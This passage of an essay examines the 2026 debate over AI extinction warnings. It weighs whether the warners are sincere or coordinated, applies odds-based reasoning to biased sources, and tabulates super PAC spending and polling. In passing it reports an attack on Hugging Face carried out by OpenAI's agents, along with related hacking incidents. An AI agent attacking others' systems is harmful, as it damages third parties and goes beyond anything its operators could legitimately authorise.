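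Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises the evidence, which includes two unnamed sources and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Coxon had earlier told Fox News "Not at all" when asked whether he worked with third parties on his campaign. If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was misleading at best. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires' questions.

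A shared publicist is also weak evidence of a shared plan, because the firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who regards Yudkowsky's ideas as dangerous.

The Review goes further and presents the whole summer's events as one premeditated effort. It notes that Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended AI bill the same day, and both men had taken donations from Anthropic. But legislators often respond quickly to alarming news, and this news came from the actions of OpenAI's agents, not from Anthropic. The Review does not show that Coxon and Amodei planned their announcements together, or that Amodei directed the open letter. It would also need to explain why Altman and Musk, who are bitter rivals and both compete with Anthropic,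 supported the same proposal. A simpler explanation is that the attack frightened many people at once, and that campaigners who had prepared for years used the opportunity.

### Do the warners believe what they say?

Campaigners often hire publicists and give newspapers advance notice, so a planned launch is weak evidence of whether someone is sincere. What the person gave up is better evidence. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company vested. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, sees the resignation as part of a media strategy orchestrated by a network that Coxon belonged to before he worked in AI. Yet even Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI, says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon's long history in the movement makes his conversion less surprising, but it also suggests that he didn't invent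 his fear for publicity.

The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that companies would not discourage staff from discussing extinction if they were using it as marketing. This is a fair point about ordinary staff but a weaker defence of executives, who may want to control the message themselves.

Anthropic's leaders have the clearest financial interest. A coordinated slowdown could protect the company's position among the leading AI developers, and Amodei proposed one about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic had also privately promoted a draft law that would let the government halt training for at most 45 days. But Amodei had worried about AI for years before he had a company to protect, and his warnings caused political trouble that, according to Curi and Caputo, worried investors. Most likely, he believes the danger is real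 and also prefers remedies that are acceptable to his company.

### Why a campaign would not make AI safe

If an organization that benefits from alarm about AI extinction pays people to raise it, there is good reason to distrust them, but their warning may still be true and should be checked.

The odds rule from the first section shows how distrust should change a belief. Suppose you give extinction a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. An expert then gives a warning that he is three times as likely to give if the danger is real, so your odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Later you learn that he would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real. His warning is therefore not evidence for or against the danger, and you should return to 5% but have no reason to go lower.

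Some critics accept that an argument's source doesn't settle whether it is true. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and finds it troubling that so many people who fear AI hold them. But it says we can't conclude from this that "AI is fine". *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the movement's own forum, likewise says we should judge the argument "on its merits and not the pedigree of its proponent".

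A reader who believed in the danger only because Coxon seemed spontaneous should now believe in it less. Other reasons to believe in it, such as Christiano's point about reward-trained agents and OpenAI's own disclosures, do not depend on him. Likewise, Sankar sells AI software and Sacks is a venture capitalist, but these critics' interests do not make them wrong about the harm a slowdown would do or the danger of giving a few people too much power.

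### How the movement has replied

Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He thinks members should explain their ideas better, and he sees the attention as an opportunity because people have become curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no spokesperson, though he admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

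Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at the movement's conference in New York, at first found its interest in AI off-putting, but now thinks nobody would take the danger seriously without these pioneers. Peter Singer, whose arguments about animals and distant strangers are close to the memo's targets, does not appear to have replied publicly. Anthropic's leaders have responded mainly by distancing themselves from the movement.

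These replies answer the caricature better than the complaint about funding. Robinson can fairly say that effective altruism is about much more than AI, but a few donors still fund many of the groups that warn about AI and some of those that evaluate it. The groups could address this complaint by naming their funders in every warning they publish and by finding other donors.

### Election spending on both sides

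Two networks dominated political spending on AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, made up of super PACs and a nonprofit, wanted light federal rules to replace state AI laws. Public First supported candidates who favoured stricter oversight. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The table combines fundraising totals from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* with spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

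| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Anthropic (about half) | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others |
| Raised before the election | $80m | $125m |
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63m | At least $54m |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled | 10 | 41 |
| Primary of Alex Bores in New York | $15m for him | $8m against him |

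Leading the Future had a higher success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. It helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, although Public First spent almost twice as much on that race. Fortune (2026) reports that by June this was the only race in which the two sides had opposed each other directly. The defeat mobilised supporters of regulation. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman, the company's president, funding the network, and he backed out of giving it a second $25m.

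Both networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and advertising can matter more. They put $50.7m into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8m backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, but several of the Republicans it supported lost.

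The technology industry also spent money outside these networks. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) cites an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry's influence, that over $20m went to state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116m to political causes, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent over $445m, but he had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, so his spending can't simply be counted as opposition to regulation.

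This spending undermines the claim that the campaign was one-sided, because rich donors organised on both sides. Most of Leading the Future's ads did not mention AI. The biggest known donor to Public First, which favours regulation, was an AI company. That fits Sacks's original suspicion of Anthropic better than his later theory about effective altruist billionaires.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans supported AI regulation before the attacks of September 2026. CNN's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported a Gallup poll on the subject and a Pew survey in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The polls in the table asked different questions, so the percentages do not form a trend.

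| Date | Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gallup, US adults | The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| September 2026 | Politico, Americans | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Soon after Coxon's resignation | David Shor, voters | It is very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival" | 64% |
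| November 2026 | NBC exit poll, voters | AI will harm society more than it will help | About two-thirds |
| November 2026 | Exit poll, voters | AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision | 56% |

Shor's wording is easy to agree with, because a person can think it likely that AI "could" pose a threat while considering extinction very improbable. AI also ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance in Shor's polling, roughly level with crime, although its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. The 56% in the exit poll is consistent with this ranking, because respondents could call several issues major factors and the question included data centres. Many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills, and 43 cities voted to restrict them.

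Nolan and Forlini observe that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. The attacks clearly did not end public concern, but nobody can show whether they increased or reduced it, because no published poll appears to have asked the same people the same question before and after they heard the attacks. Coxon's thread, the hacking incidents and the fight over data centres could also have changed opinion in the same weeks.

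Researchers could settle the question by showing the memo's claims to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about extinction. Republicans' answers would matter most. Shor found that large majorities in both parties support immediate government action on AI, and a campaign that makes AI safety sound like a left-wing cult could end that agreement without persuading most people that AI is safe.
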